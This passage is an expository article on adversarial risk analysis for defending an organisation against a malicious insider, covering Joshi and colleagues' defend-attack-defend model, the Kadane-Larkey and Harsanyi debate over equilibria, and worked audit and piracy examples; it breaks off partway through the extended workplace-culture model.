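# Adversarial risk analysis for defending against a strategic insider

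## The decision an organisation faces when one of its own people may attack

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method for choosing a defence against an opponent who can study the defence and plan around it. The analyst takes one side, usually the defender's. The defender puts probabilities on what her opponent will do, works out how well each of her options would do on average, and picks the best. David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced the method in 2009, and *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) lists later applications to piracy, counter-terrorism and cyber-security.

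Joshi, Rios and Rios Insua (2019) applied adversarial risk analysis to the insider, someone an organisation trusts who may attack it. Their paper, *Insider threat modeling*, appeared in IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security in 2021 and is the main treatment of insiders by this method. They call the organisation "she" and the insider "he", which keeps the two sides distinct in long calculations.

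### Who counts as an insider

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider broadly, as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's people, buildings, data or networks, or who has inside knowledge of them. This includes employees, contractors, vendors, repair workers with a badge, and former engineers who remember how the systems work.

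The harm does not have to be deliberate either. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) covers malicious, complacent and unintentional acts. A negligent insider knows the rules and ignores them, for instance by letting a stranger follow him through a secure door. An accidental one makes a mistake, such as mistyping an address and emailing a confidential document to a competitor. A malicious one wants money, or revenge for a missed promotion. The agency revised its guide for employers in September 2026, adding material on remote work and on insiders who tamper with AI systems. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes the new version as covering the same range of conduct.

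ARA models a person's choice about whether to attack. A clerk who mistypes an address has no plan to forecast, so ordinary accident statistics may serve well enough. Joshi and colleagues therefore define their attacker as a malicious insider and include inadvertent harm only in a second model, through workplace culture. They suggest treating a team of insiders as a single attacker. From here on, "insider" means someone who may attack on purpose.

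An insider starts with access that an outside attacker lacks. He may hold a privileged account, and much of what he does to prepare an attack looks like his job. He also knows a good deal about the defences because he works under them every day. Joshi and colleagues assume that he sees all the preventive measures before he acts. This assumption simplifies the analysis but is probably too strong for some workplaces, since few employees know about every alarm on the network.

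The other difference is that the organisation may discover an attack without knowing who carried it out. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an insider who passes sensitive information to a competitor. The organisation learns of the leak, but its investigation fails to identify the leaker. The organisation can make the next leak harder, but the leaker still has his job and his access, and he has learned something about how it investigates. An insider therefore has reason to stay hidden both to avoid punishment and to be able to attack again.

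### The order of events

The defender decides once before the attack and once after it. The table shows the sequence, with the options from Joshi and colleagues' example of an organisation protecting its data.

| Event | Symbol | What settles it | Options in the data example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial defence | d1 | The defender's choice | Anomaly detection with tools that trace data; security measures with staff training; random audits |
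| Attack | a | The insider's choice, once he has seen d1 | Small, medium or large |
| Outcome | s | Chance, given d1 and a | Success or failure |
| Detection | e | Chance, given d1, a and s | Insider identified or not |
| Follow-up response | d2 | The defender's choice, once she has seen s and e | Major upgrade, minor upgrade or no upgrade |

"Detection" here means identifying the attacker, not noticing the attack. Each of the three decisions can include the option of doing nothing, so the scheme also covers an insider who considers attacking but stays loyal.

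The order of moves affects both sides' choices. The defender should judge an initial defence partly by what it will let her do later. For example, a tool that often identifies the culprit makes the follow-up response more useful. The insider also has reason to look ahead, because a theft that provokes a major upgrade may be his last. By Joshi and colleagues' account, earlier models differed: Liu and colleagues (2008) had both sides move at the same time, while Kantzavelou and Katsikas (2010) had the attacker move first, which leaves out the defences already in place. The five-step version also simplifies the problem by stopping after one attack and one response, whereas real disputes between an organisation and a hidden insider can run for years.

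### Probability, utility and expected utility

Nobody can look up the chance that a particular payroll clerk will steal data next year. The probabilities in ARA are therefore subjective, and each one measures how confident the defender is that something will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the mathematics does not require this interpretation and that one could use objective chances instead. A defender facing insiders can rarely do so, because many organisations do not disclose incidents.

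Utility is a number for how strongly the defender prefers one result to another. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability given that option:

EU(option) = Σ P(result | option) × U(result)

Suppose a firm keeps product designs in an archive and customer records in a database. Losing the designs would reduce its utility by 100 units, and losing the records would reduce it by 80. Installing a monitoring system would reduce it by 10 units per store. For simplicity, assume that monitoring stops every theft from a store and that every attempt on an unmonitored store succeeds. The security manager assigns a 20% probability to an attempt on the archive, 10% to an attempt on the database and 70% to no attempt.

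With no monitoring, the expected utility is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−80) = −28. If she monitors the archive, she loses 10 units and still expects to lose 0.1 × 80 = 8 from the database, so the expected utility is −18. The first column of results below gives all four options calculated this way, and monitoring the archive alone has the highest expected utility.

| Option | Attack probabilities stay fixed | Insider switches to the unmonitored store |
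|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | −28 | −28 |
| Monitor the archive | −18 | −34 |
| Monitor the database | −30 | −40 |
| Monitor both | −20 | −20 |

The units of utility are arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding the same amount to each would not change the choice. But the defender has to supply more than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who sees a 60% chance of rain. If he values staying dry with an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0 and walking dry without one at 10, he should take the umbrella (an expected utility of 5 against 4). If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, he should leave it at home (4 against 4.4), although he ranks the three outcomes in the same order. Similarly, a security manager who knows that losing the designs is worse than losing the records still has to judge how much worse before choosing a defence.

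Expected utility is also a rule for how people should choose, and the same entry notes that it often predicts their actual choices poorly. The defender can follow the rule herself without assuming that the insider does. If she assumes that he does, she is making a claim about his psychology that needs its own evidence.

### Why an insider is not like a storm

In the first column of results, theft behaves like bad weather. A flood wall changes how much damage a storm does to a building, but not the chance of the storm. Maintenance does make a pump less likely to fail, but servicing one pump doesn't make the pump beside it fail more often.

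An insider who finds the archive monitored can turn to the database, and the second column assumes he always does. Monitoring only the archive then leaves a 30% chance of losing the customer records, for an expected utility of −10 − 0.3 × 80 = −34, which is worse than buying nothing. The best choice is to monitor both stores. Monitoring only the archive was the best choice in the first column by just 2 units, and a certain switch lowers its expected utility by 16, so it is no longer the best choice once the chance of his switching passes one in eight.

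*Nature plays with dice*, a study of how to divide a limited budget among sites, reaches a similar result in more general form. It recommends concentrating the money on the priority sites where it has most effect when the danger comes from chance, but when the danger comes from an adversary, the best policy is to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. The proof covers only effects that grow in proportion to spending, but the two-store firm faces the same contrast.

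The simplest measure of risk multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) accepts that this may be adequate in some engineering, but adds that once an intelligent adversary observes the defender's decision, the probability has to depend on that decision. Writing about terrorism, Rios and Rios Insua report that Cox, and Brown and Cox, likewise objected to analysts treating attackers' actions much like random accidents. The defender therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance of an insider attack for each defence she might put in place.

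### Games, equilibria and what the players must know

Game theory, the established mathematics of such situations, starts from the same observation. A game is a situation in which someone's best action depends on what she expects others to do, and a description of one lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller choosing among three bridges, one of them safe, one under falling rocks and one full of cobras. If he only has to avoid the rocks and the snakes, he can watch them for a while and estimate his chances. If an armed pursuer is also waiting on the far bank, he has to predict which bridge she will guard. She will guard the safe bridge if she expects him to choose it, which gives him a reason to choose another, but she can anticipate that reasoning too, whichever bridge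 it leads him to.

The usual way to resolve this circular reasoning is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Suppose a guard can watch either the archive or the database, and a thief must choose one to target without knowing which she is watching. If she is certain to watch the archive, he will go to the database, but then she would do better to watch the database. Any pair of fixed choices gives one of them a reason to switch. In equilibrium, both choose at random, with probabilities such that neither could gain by changing their own strategy.

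To calculate an equilibrium, an analyst normally needs strong assumptions about what the players know. The standard one is common knowledge, which means that all the players know something, know that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. In the textbook case, the whole game is common knowledge, including each player's utilities. For an insider, that would include how much he resents his employer, which is what he has most reason to conceal.

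John Harsanyi relaxed this in the late 1960s with Bayesian games, in which a player can be unsure of another's utilities and assign probabilities to them. These games usually make a different assumption, the common prior, in which all players start with the same probabilities over whatever is hidden and know that they do. Their views then differ only because they later learn different things. If the defender starts with a 2% chance that an employee in a given post bears a grudge, the employee must also start with 2%, before considering his own feelings, and each must know the other's starting figure. Joshi and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic and say that methods for avoiding it within Bayesian game theory have not been widely adopted.

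### The method in outline

ARA requires only the defender's own beliefs and preferences. She treats the insider's action as another uncertain event and writes down an attack forecast, p_D(a|d1), which gives her probability for each attack under each initial defence she might choose. She can get this forecast by direct elicitation, from herself or an expert, or build a modelled forecast by analysing the insider's decision while allowing for her uncertainty about his aims and beliefs. She adds her probabilities that an attack would succeed and that she would identify the attacker, and her utilities for the results. She then works backwards, finding the best follow-up response to each situation she might face, averaging over outcomes, detection and attacks, and choosing the initial defence with the highest expected utility. In the two-store firm, she would have to estimate how likely the insider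 is to switch, and her choice between one monitoring system and two would depend on that estimate. She does not look for an equilibrium, and it is disputed whether she can safely do without one.

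## Why the defender solves only her own side of the problem

The argument over whether a player needs an equilibrium is older than ARA. In 1982, Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey of Carnegie Mellon University proposed in *Management Science* that a player does not need one. John Harsanyi, who had developed Bayesian games, replied in the same issue that she would give up something valuable without it. ARA follows Kadane and Larkey on how the defender should choose, but draws partly on Harsanyi's view of how she should form her forecast.

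### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

The founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, defined probability as long-run frequency (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017, *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*). On that definition, it is hard to give a probability to a single choice by a particular opponent. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated probabilities as subjective, which lets a player assign one to each of the other players' moves. They recommended that she do this and then maximise her own expected utility.

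They gave no rule for what those probabilities should be. On their view, as the philosopher Isaac Levi explains it in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), whether an opponent is rational, or believes the defender is, is a question of fact, just like what he wants. The defender should use whatever evidence she has about how he has behaved and how he is likely to behave now. If all players reason this way, they may not reach a Nash equilibrium.

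This approach also changes which features of a game matter. Game theorists usually distinguish zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, from other games. Kadane and Larkey found that distinction unimportant, presumably because an opponent's payoffs affect a player's choice only through her forecast of what he will do. They gave more weight to whether the players meet once or repeatedly. In repeated play she can base her forecast on his past choices, but she may have very little evidence in a single encounter.

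Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that rejecting equilibrium concepts meant "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even players who doubt each other's rationality can use game theory to form reasonable expectations. According to Larrouy and Lecouteux, Harsanyi wanted a theory of how to choose the probabilities rationally, whereas Kadane and Larkey suggested looking to cognitive psychology.

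Harsanyi's assumption that the opponent is rational helps the defender only if it is true. An engineer who has quietly sold designs for three years is probably calculating, but one who wipes a server in a rage on his last day probably isn't. A manager who assumes the angry engineer is calculating will forecast badly. Under Kadane and Larkey's approach, the manager can assign a probability to each possibility.

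Equilibrium reasoning can also fail to produce advice. Larrouy and Lecouteux give the example of the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A they get 3 each, and if both choose B they get 1 each. If they differ, the one who chose B gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Both choosing A is an equilibrium and so is both choosing B, so a player needs some further reason to pick one. A forecast of the other player's choice gives her one, because A is better whenever she thinks the other player is more likely than not to choose it, but she still needs a way to make that forecast.

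### From Raiffa's advice to a method

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, came to a similar position through the study of negotiation. He distinguished how someone should choose (prescription) from how people do choose (description). An adviser can prescribe for one party while describing the other, and the description may include mistakes, habits and bad temper. Raiffa set this out in *Negotiation Analysis* (2002), written with John Richardson and David Metcalfe. According to the review in Times Higher Education, the introduction describes much of the book as partisan advice to a single decision-maker.

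The field that grew up around Raiffa's work kept this asymmetry. In a chapter also called *Negotiation Analysis*, Sebenius (2007) explains that advice to one side need not assume the other is fully rational, so analysts often draw on behavioural science and experiments. They also do not generally assume common knowledge. They usually estimate how each of their client's possible actions would change the range of likely agreements, and put less effort into finding a unique equilibrium. A security manager is in much the same position as that client. She wants to know which defence to buy, and does not need to tell the insider what would be rational for him.

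Neither source had turned the idea into a general procedure for security problems. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, supplied one by extending the standard tools of risk analysis, such as influence diagrams, to problems with intelligent opponents. An influence diagram is a map of a decision, usually with squares for choices and circles for uncertain events. In a diagram of the whole conflict, the attacker's choice is a square. In the defender's own diagram it becomes a circle, because from her position his choice is something she is uncertain about. If the two sides act without seeing each other's choice, the expected utility of a defence d is:

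EU(d) = Σₐ p_D(a) × Σₛ p_D(s|d, a) × u_D(d, a, s)

The inner sum averages the defender's utility u_D over the possible outcomes s of an attack a, and the outer sum averages over attacks. If the attacker sees the defence first, the attack forecast p_D(a) becomes p_D(a|d).

The main difference between ARA and Kadane and Larkey's proposal is that in ARA the defender usually derives her forecast from a model of the attacker's decision. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) describes ARA as making Kadane and Larkey's and Raiffa's approach operational, and says that it uses game-theoretic structure to predict the opponent. Harsanyi thought game theory could give similar help to players who doubted each other's rationality. The defender uses the theory to predict the attacker's action, but does not require that action and her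 own to form an equilibrium.

### The two approaches it was set against

ARA was meant to improve on several approaches, including conventional risk analysis, which governments were then applying to terrorism. David Banks had served on a National Academy panel reviewing the risk methods of the US Department of Homeland Security. His 2008 talk, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*, covered the department's methods and three alternatives that its reviewers had proposed. Joshi and colleagues credit conventional risk analysis with solving the problem for one side only and not assuming common knowledge, two features that ARA keeps. They object that it cannot represent an adversary who thinks strategically. In the two-store firm, this fault made monitoring the archive alone look like the best choice.

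Equilibrium models represent a strategic adversary, and several researchers had already built them for insiders. Liu and colleagues (2008) modelled the conflict as a series of steps. At each step, the defender and the insider both act, the state of the system changes, and one side gains whatever the other loses. They looked for Nash equilibria. Joshi and colleagues object that this approach assumes each side fully knows the other's beliefs and preferences. They also reasonably doubt the zero-sum assumption. A stolen customer list may cost a company millions and earn the thief a few thousand, and a firm's spending on audits does not enrich its honest staff.

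Later models relaxed some of these assumptions. Kantzavelou and Katsikas (2010) dropped perfect rationality and used quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but make serious ones less often. Joshi and colleagues accept that this is more realistic, but say the model fits one application, an intrusion detection system, and would not transfer easily to others. Two papers from 2015 added a third player, an outside attacker who works with the insider. They showed that equilibria exist, but this is of limited use to a manager who does not know the payoffs.

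In the slides *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009) complain that equilibria give no partisan advice and that a game may have several. They also show that game theory and ARA can be very close. If the attacker sees the defence before he acts, analysts using either method work out his best reply to each defence and then choose the defence that does best against those replies. The difference is that the defender knows his utilities and probabilities in the standard game, while in ARA she has distributions over them.

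### Counting the judgements

Joshi and colleagues claim that ARA also needs fewer judgements. They write that in a simultaneous game with n players, ARA requires n − 1 probability distributions, while Bayesian game theory requires n(n − 1). The defender needs one forecast for each opponent, but the game theorist needs every player's view of every other player. With ten players, ARA requires 9 distributions and Bayesian game theory requires 90.

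The figure of n(n − 1) distributions is right if each player may have different beliefs about each of the others. But under the common prior usually assumed in Bayesian games, n distributions are enough, one for each player's private information, if that information is independent across players.

The figure of n − 1 is right if the defender elicits her forecasts directly. If she models her opponents' decisions, she needs three kinds of judgement about each of them: his utilities, his probabilities for the outcomes, and what he expects each of the other n − 1 players to do. That makes (n − 1) × (n + 1) judgements, or 99 with ten players. With one defender and one insider it makes three, which are the three random quantities in Joshi and colleagues' two-player example. The game theorist also needs utilities and outcome probabilities, so comparing 99 with 90 would not be fair either. If the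 insider can see the defence, the defender needs a forecast for each defence she is considering.

So solving only the defender's side requires fewer numbers under direct elicitation, but it is doubtful that it does otherwise, and with only two players the reduction is not large. The more important advantage is that the defender uses only her own judgements. She does not have to find figures that the insider would also accept, or assume that he knows hers. Joshi and colleagues add that averaging and then picking a maximum is easier than searching for an equilibrium. But Camacho and colleagues, who design algorithms for ARA, call its computational requirements "non-negligible", because the analyst has to simulate the attacker's problem many times before solving the defender's.

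### An audit game

A small invented game shows why the choice between the two methods matters. An insider has one chance to steal, and the defender decides whether to audit. An audit lowers her utility by 1 and stops any theft, while a theft she does not audit lowers it by 10. The insider's utility rises by 5 if he gets away with the theft and falls by 10 if she catches him.

| | Insider steals | Insider stays honest |
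|---|---|---|
| Defender audits | −1, −10 | −1, 0 |
| Defender does not audit | −10, 5 | 0, 0 |

As with the guard and the thief, no pair of fixed choices is stable. Let q be the probability that he steals. Her expected utility is −10q if she doesn't audit and −1 if she does, so she is indifferent when q = 0.1. If she audits with probability x, his expected utility from stealing is 5(1 − x) − 10x = 5 − 15x, which is zero when x = 1/3. In equilibrium, he steals with probability 0.1, she audits with probability 1/3, and her expected utility is −1.

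In equilibrium, each player's probability depends only on the other's payoffs. If the firm doubles the insider's punishment to 20, the equilibrium audit rate falls from 1/3 to 1/5, but the insider still steals with probability 0.1. That may be a fair description of two players who have fully adjusted to each other, but it is an odd forecast for a particular employee, because it would be the same if he stood to gain twice as much from stealing.

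Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, notes that a player in equilibrium has no reason of his own to randomise and does so only to keep the others from changing their strategies. He therefore interprets the probabilities as other people's uncertainty about what the player will do. On this interpretation, 0.1 is the defender's forecast of theft, so it can be compared directly with the forecast in ARA.

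A defender using ARA starts from what she believes about this insider. Suppose for now that he cannot see whether she audits. If she puts the probability of theft at 0.05, she loses 0.5 on average by not auditing, which is less than the 1 she loses by auditing, so she never audits. If she puts it at 0.2, she loses 2 on average by not auditing, so she always audits. She would consider randomising only if her forecast were exactly 0.1.

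Harsanyi would say that the defender has ignored what she knows about the insider's rationality. But if the two have only common knowledge that both are rational, any probability of theft she forecasts from 0 to 1, including 0.05 and 0.2, is compatible with that knowledge. The insider might steal because he expects no audit. He might expect no audit because he thinks she trusts him, and she might trust him because she thinks he fears an audit. Similar reasoning can justify his staying honest.

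Aumann proves that if the players also share a common prior, and it is common knowledge that they are rational, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. This is a broader kind of equilibrium than Nash's, in which the players may act on related signals and none of them gains by ignoring his own. In the audit game, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, so adding the common prior forces the defender's forecast to be 0.1.

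Aumann defends the common prior assumption on the ground that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. To show what can happen without it, he gives an example of a zero-sum game in which each player can expect to win 3, although one can win only what the other loses. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and points out that Aumann's claim depends on it. A company and an employee who is thinking of robbing it have not always had the same information. Aumann's theory allows for that only if both sides would have assigned the same probabilities before their information differed, and a security manager cannot check this.

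Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, answered Kadane and Larkey without assuming a common prior. They proposed that players avoid any combination of choices that would let an outsider take money from the group at no risk by betting with all of them. Players who follow this rule behave as if they had a common prior. The rule is attractive for traders in a market, but it is harder to see why a firm and a thief should follow it, since they have no shared money to protect.

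### When the insider learns the policy

The main objection to one-sided analysis is that the defender's forecast can lead her to a policy that makes the forecast false, and it does not require a common prior. Suppose the defender puts the probability of theft at 0.05 and never audits. After a year, the insider has noticed that nobody checks. He now steals for certain, and she loses 10 instead of the 0.5 she expected.

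The defender who always audits has a milder version of the same problem. Her insider stays honest, so she pays 1 for each audit and finds nothing. If she takes the clean record as evidence that he is trustworthy, she lowers her forecast of theft and stops auditing, and he starts to steal. A game theorist can fairly say that the equilibrium is the only pair of strategies that neither side would want to change after learning the other's.

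The defender used the wrong forecast. If the insider can observe her defence, her forecast of theft has to depend on it. With the payoffs above, the probability of theft under a known policy of never auditing is 1, not 0.05. Once she conditions on the policy, her expected utility is −10 if she never audits and −1 if she always audits.

She can also do better by committing to random audits. Joshi and colleagues include random audits among the initial defences in their example, and Aumann argues that if a player can irrevocably commit to a random strategy, the commitment should count as an action in its own right. Suppose she announces an audit rate and the insider believes her. He steals if the rate is below 1/3. In the last column below, she gives a 10% probability that he would gain 20 from a theft, perhaps because he has a buyer waiting. An insider with that much to gain steals at any rate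 below 2/3.

| Announced audit rate | Insider's average result from stealing, if he would gain 5 | Defender's expected utility, if he would certainly gain 5 | Defender's expected utility, with a 10% chance that he would gain 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | −7.3 | −7.3 |
| 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.35 | −1 |
| 0.70 | −5.5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 1 | −10 | −1 | −1 |

If she is certain that he would gain 5, she should audit 35% of the time, which deters him at about a third of her equilibrium cost. With the 10% doubt, she should audit 70% of the time. The higher rate becomes the better of the two once the doubt passes about 5%. The improvement over the original equilibrium comes from her acting first and in the open, so not all of it is due to ARA. A game theorist who let the defender move first and allowed for the same two kinds of insider would arrive at the same rates.

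This answers the objection when the insider sees the policy and believes it. Often he sees only part of it. He may know that two colleagues had audits last year but not how the firm chose them, or he may take something small to find out whether anyone notices. If he sees nothing, the defender's forecast of his actions can't vary with the policy she chooses, and it has to rest on what he expects her to do. That depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on, with no natural end. Camacho and colleagues stop the regress by assuming that the attacker does not treat the defender as a strategic player, though an insider who has watched his employer for ten years may well treat her as one.

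The insider must also believe the announced audit rate. At a rate of 35% he stays honest, so every audit costs the defender 1 and catches nobody, and she would save money on any given day by skipping it. If he suspects that she will, the announced rate no longer deters him. She may need a way to commit herself to the rate, such as a contract with an outside auditor who picks the dates at random.

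Conditioning on the defence also does not make the forecast correct. If the insider's gain is larger than the defender assumed, she will audit too rarely and find out only from her losses. In this game, switching to the equilibrium audit rate of 1/3 would not protect a defender who distrusts her forecast. At that rate the insider is indifferent between stealing and staying honest, and if he steals every time, she loses 7 on average. If she audits every time, she loses 1 whatever he does, which is the same as her expected loss in equilibrium.

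## The defend-attack-defend model of an insider attack

In the audit game the defender moved only once, but a real employer also responds after a theft. Analysts call this sequence defend-attack-defend, and Rios and colleagues treat it as one of three basic models for building larger counter-terrorism models. Brown, Carlyle, Wood and Salmeron had earlier solved it as three nested optimisations. The defender chooses the defence that minimises damage, assuming that the attacker will then do as much harm as he can and that she will then limit that harm as well as she can. ARA keeps the order of moves but replaces the worst attack with a forecast of what the attacker will do. This suits insiders, since an employee who copies a customer list before joining a competitor usually wants the list and is not trying to do the greatest possible damage.

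### What the defender has to supply

Joshi and colleagues ask the defender for four inputs:

- **p_D(a|d1)**, the attack forecast. Suppose for now that she already has it.
- **p_D(s|d1, a)**, her probability that an attack of a given kind succeeds against a given initial defence.
- **p_D(e|d1, a, s)**, her probability of identifying the attacker. It can depend on the outcome, because a thief who fails may leave different traces from one who succeeds.
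- **u_D(d1, s, e, d2)**, her utility for each combination of initial defence, outcome, detection and follow-up response.

Even a small problem like the data example, with three initial defences, three sizes of attack and three possible responses, requires the defender to specify 69 numbers. These are 6 probabilities for the attack forecast (the third for each defence follows from the other two), 9 for success, 18 for identification, and 36 utilities.

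Joshi and colleagues simplify their example by adding separate utilities for the initial defence, the combination of outcome and detection, and the response. This cuts the 36 utilities to 10, but it also makes the same response best in every situation, so the defender gains nothing by waiting to see what happened. They accept that in real life the value of an upgrade would probably depend on whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender had identified the attacker.

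The utility function also leaves out the attack itself. If s records only success or failure, stealing ten files counts the same as stealing ten million. A defender who cares about the difference should define the outcomes more finely, for example by the amount stolen.

### Working backwards

The defender solves the problem by backward induction, starting with her last decision. By then she knows her initial defence, the outcome and whether she has identified the attacker, so she picks the response with the highest utility:

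d2*(d1, s, e) = the d2 that maximises u_D(d1, s, e, d2)

She does this for every situation she might face. Next she takes one initial defence and one attack, and averages over what could follow, assuming that she will respond in the best way each time:

EU(d1, a) = Σₛ p_D(s|d1, a) × Σₑ p_D(e|d1, a, s) × u_D(d1, s, e, d2*(d1, s, e))

The inner sum averages over whether she identifies the attacker, and the outer sum over whether the attack succeeds. She then averages over the attacks, using her forecast for that initial defence:

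EU(d1) = Σₐ p_D(a|d1) × EU(d1, a)

Finally she chooses the initial defence with the highest expected utility:

d1* = the d1 that maximises EU(d1)

The result is a complete plan, with an initial defence and a response to each situation that could follow it. The data example has four such situations (success or failure, identified or not) and three possible responses, so each initial defence has 3⁴ = 81 possible response plans. With three initial defences, there are 243 plans in all. By working backwards, the defender makes 12 choices of response and one choice of initial defence instead of comparing all 243 plans directly.

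Because the defender solves for her last decision first, the solution excludes threats that she would not want to carry out. A bank may warn its staff that it prosecutes every thief, yet after a theft it may prefer a quiet dismissal to a public trial. In that case d2* is the dismissal, and an insider who understands the bank will expect it. For the threat to deter anyone, the bank has to commit to prosecuting in advance, as with the announced audit rate.

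Rios Insua and colleagues analysed a similar sequence for the owner of a Spanish tuna-fishing ship sailing past Somalia. She can sail unguarded, hire one or two armed guards, or take the long route round the Cape of Good Hope. If pirates seize the ship, she can do nothing, pay a ransom or call in the navy. The costs include €7 million for the ship and €2.04 million for each life lost. For an unguarded ship, doing nothing costs €15.16 million, paying the ransom €2.3 million and calling in the navy €4.28 million, so she should pay. Paying is also cheapest if she has hired guards, although the total is higher because Rios Insua and colleagues assume the pirates kill the guards.

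| Initial defence | Cost if seized, with the best response (€ million) | Chance of attack | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected cost (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guards | 2.30 | 0.1931 | 0.40 | 0.178 |
| One guard | 4.39 | 0.0181 | 0.10 | 0.058 |
| Two guards | 6.53 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| Long route | – | – | – | 0.500 |

One guard has the lowest expected cost. But Rios Insua and colleagues use three utility functions that give extra weight to large losses, and the long route is best under the most cautious of them.

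The owner's response also affects how her initial options compare. If she were determined to refuse to pay the pirates, an unguarded voyage would cost €1.17 million on average, more than twice as much as the long route. If she were willing to pay, it would cost about a third as much. This calculation keeps the chance of attack fixed, though pirates who expected no ransom would presumably look for another ship.

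### Why identifying the insider is a separate step

The ship owner can choose her response without knowing who the pirates are, but the thief's identity matters to an employer because it determines whether he will continue to work there. Joshi and colleagues left this out of a draft they submitted in February 2019, in which the defender's response depended only on her initial defence and the outcome. The later version adds e, which they say no earlier game-theoretic model of insiders had taken into account.

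Suppose that an insider has copied a product design. The defender can buy a major upgrade for 30 units of utility or a minor one for 5. If she has identified him, she can dismiss him, and she also knows which gap in her defences he used. Either upgrade closes that gap, which is worth 20 units as protection against other staff. If she hasn't identified him, he is still there and can look for another gap. She expects him to stay for five years. The major upgrade would save her 10 units in each of those years and the minor one 2. After subtracting the costs, the upgrades are worth this much compared with doing nothing:

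| | Major upgrade | Minor upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Insider unidentified | 20 | 5 |
| Insider identified | −10 | 15 |

The defender should choose the major upgrade if the insider is unidentified and the minor one if she knows who he is. With a 0.7 chance that he is unidentified, this policy is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 15 = 18.5 on average. Always choosing the minor upgrade is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8.

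| Chance that he is unidentified | Adapt the response | Always minor | Always major |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 | 14 | −7 |

When the chance is only 0.1, the minor upgrade is the right choice nine times out of ten, so adapting adds 1.5 to the value of always choosing it. At 0.7, adapting adds 10.5, for a total of 18.5. But a defender who had to choose without knowing whether she could identify the insider would do better with the major upgrade, which is worth 11, so knowing is worth 18.5 − 11 = 7.5. That is also the most she should accept in delay and further losses to let an investigation finish before she picks an upgrade.

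If the defender ignores the response, she may buy the wrong initial defence. Suppose the 0.7 applies if she relies on random audits, and the 0.1 if she installs tools that trace who opened each file. Before any upgrade, she loses 70 from a successful theft if the thief is unidentified and 60 if she identifies him. For simplicity, assume the insider is certain to steal and succeed under either defence.

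| | Random audits | Tracing tools | Advantage of tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result of the theft, before any upgrade | −67 | −61 | 6 |
| With a minor upgrade every time | −59 | −47 | 12 |
| With the best upgrade each time | −48.5 | −45.5 | 3 |

If the tracing tools cost 6 units more than the audits, a planner who assumes a minor upgrade every time will wrongly buy them, because she overestimates the value of identifying the thief. With a minor upgrade every time, an unidentified thief leaves her 20 units worse off than an identified one, but with the best response the difference is only 5. Identifying the thief matters less if she can also respond well without knowing who he is, although tracing tools can make the follow-up more useful by showing her which gap to close.

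The size of the possible mistake depends on how likely a theft is. If the probability of a successful theft were 0.1 under either defence, and nothing else differed between them, tracing would be worth an extra 0.3 units if the defender chose the best response and 1.2 if the defender always made a minor upgrade. The two ways of planning would disagree only if the difference in price lay between those figures.

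In practice, identification is rarely a yes or no. An investigation may narrow the suspects to three people, or it may blame the wrong person, leaving the real thief with access while the defender thinks he is gone. In the example, the defender should still choose the minor upgrade after naming a suspect unless the chance that she has the wrong person exceeds 62.5%. This threshold leaves out the harm to an innocent employee, which a complete utility function would include.

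### When the defence changes the workplace

So far the initial defence has affected only the insider's choice and its results, but it may also affect other staff. Those who feel that their employer is spying on them may stop reporting suspicious behaviour or find ways round the rules, and in the worst case one of them may decide to attack. Joshi and colleagues allow for these reactions in a second model, though how often they occur is a question for the field evidence.

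The extended model adds two uncertain events between the initial defence and the attack. The first is the organisation's culture (c), which is either good or "not so good". In a good culture, most employees do their work properly and follow the security procedures, so colleagues report suspicious activity promptly. The second is whether the culture blocks the attack (b). If it does, the game ends. Otherwise the insider attacks, and the outcome, detection and response follow as before.

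The defender now also needs p_D(c|d1), her probability of a good culture under each initial defence, and p_D(b|d1, c), her probability that such a culture would block an attack. Joshi and colleagues suggest she could base the first on staff surveys. Her other probabilities now apply to attacks that get through, and her utility also depends on b.

She again works backwards. She finds her best response, and averages over detection, outcomes and attacks to get EU(d1, b), the expected utility of a defence when the culture has or hasn't blocked the attack. Then comes the extra averaging step:

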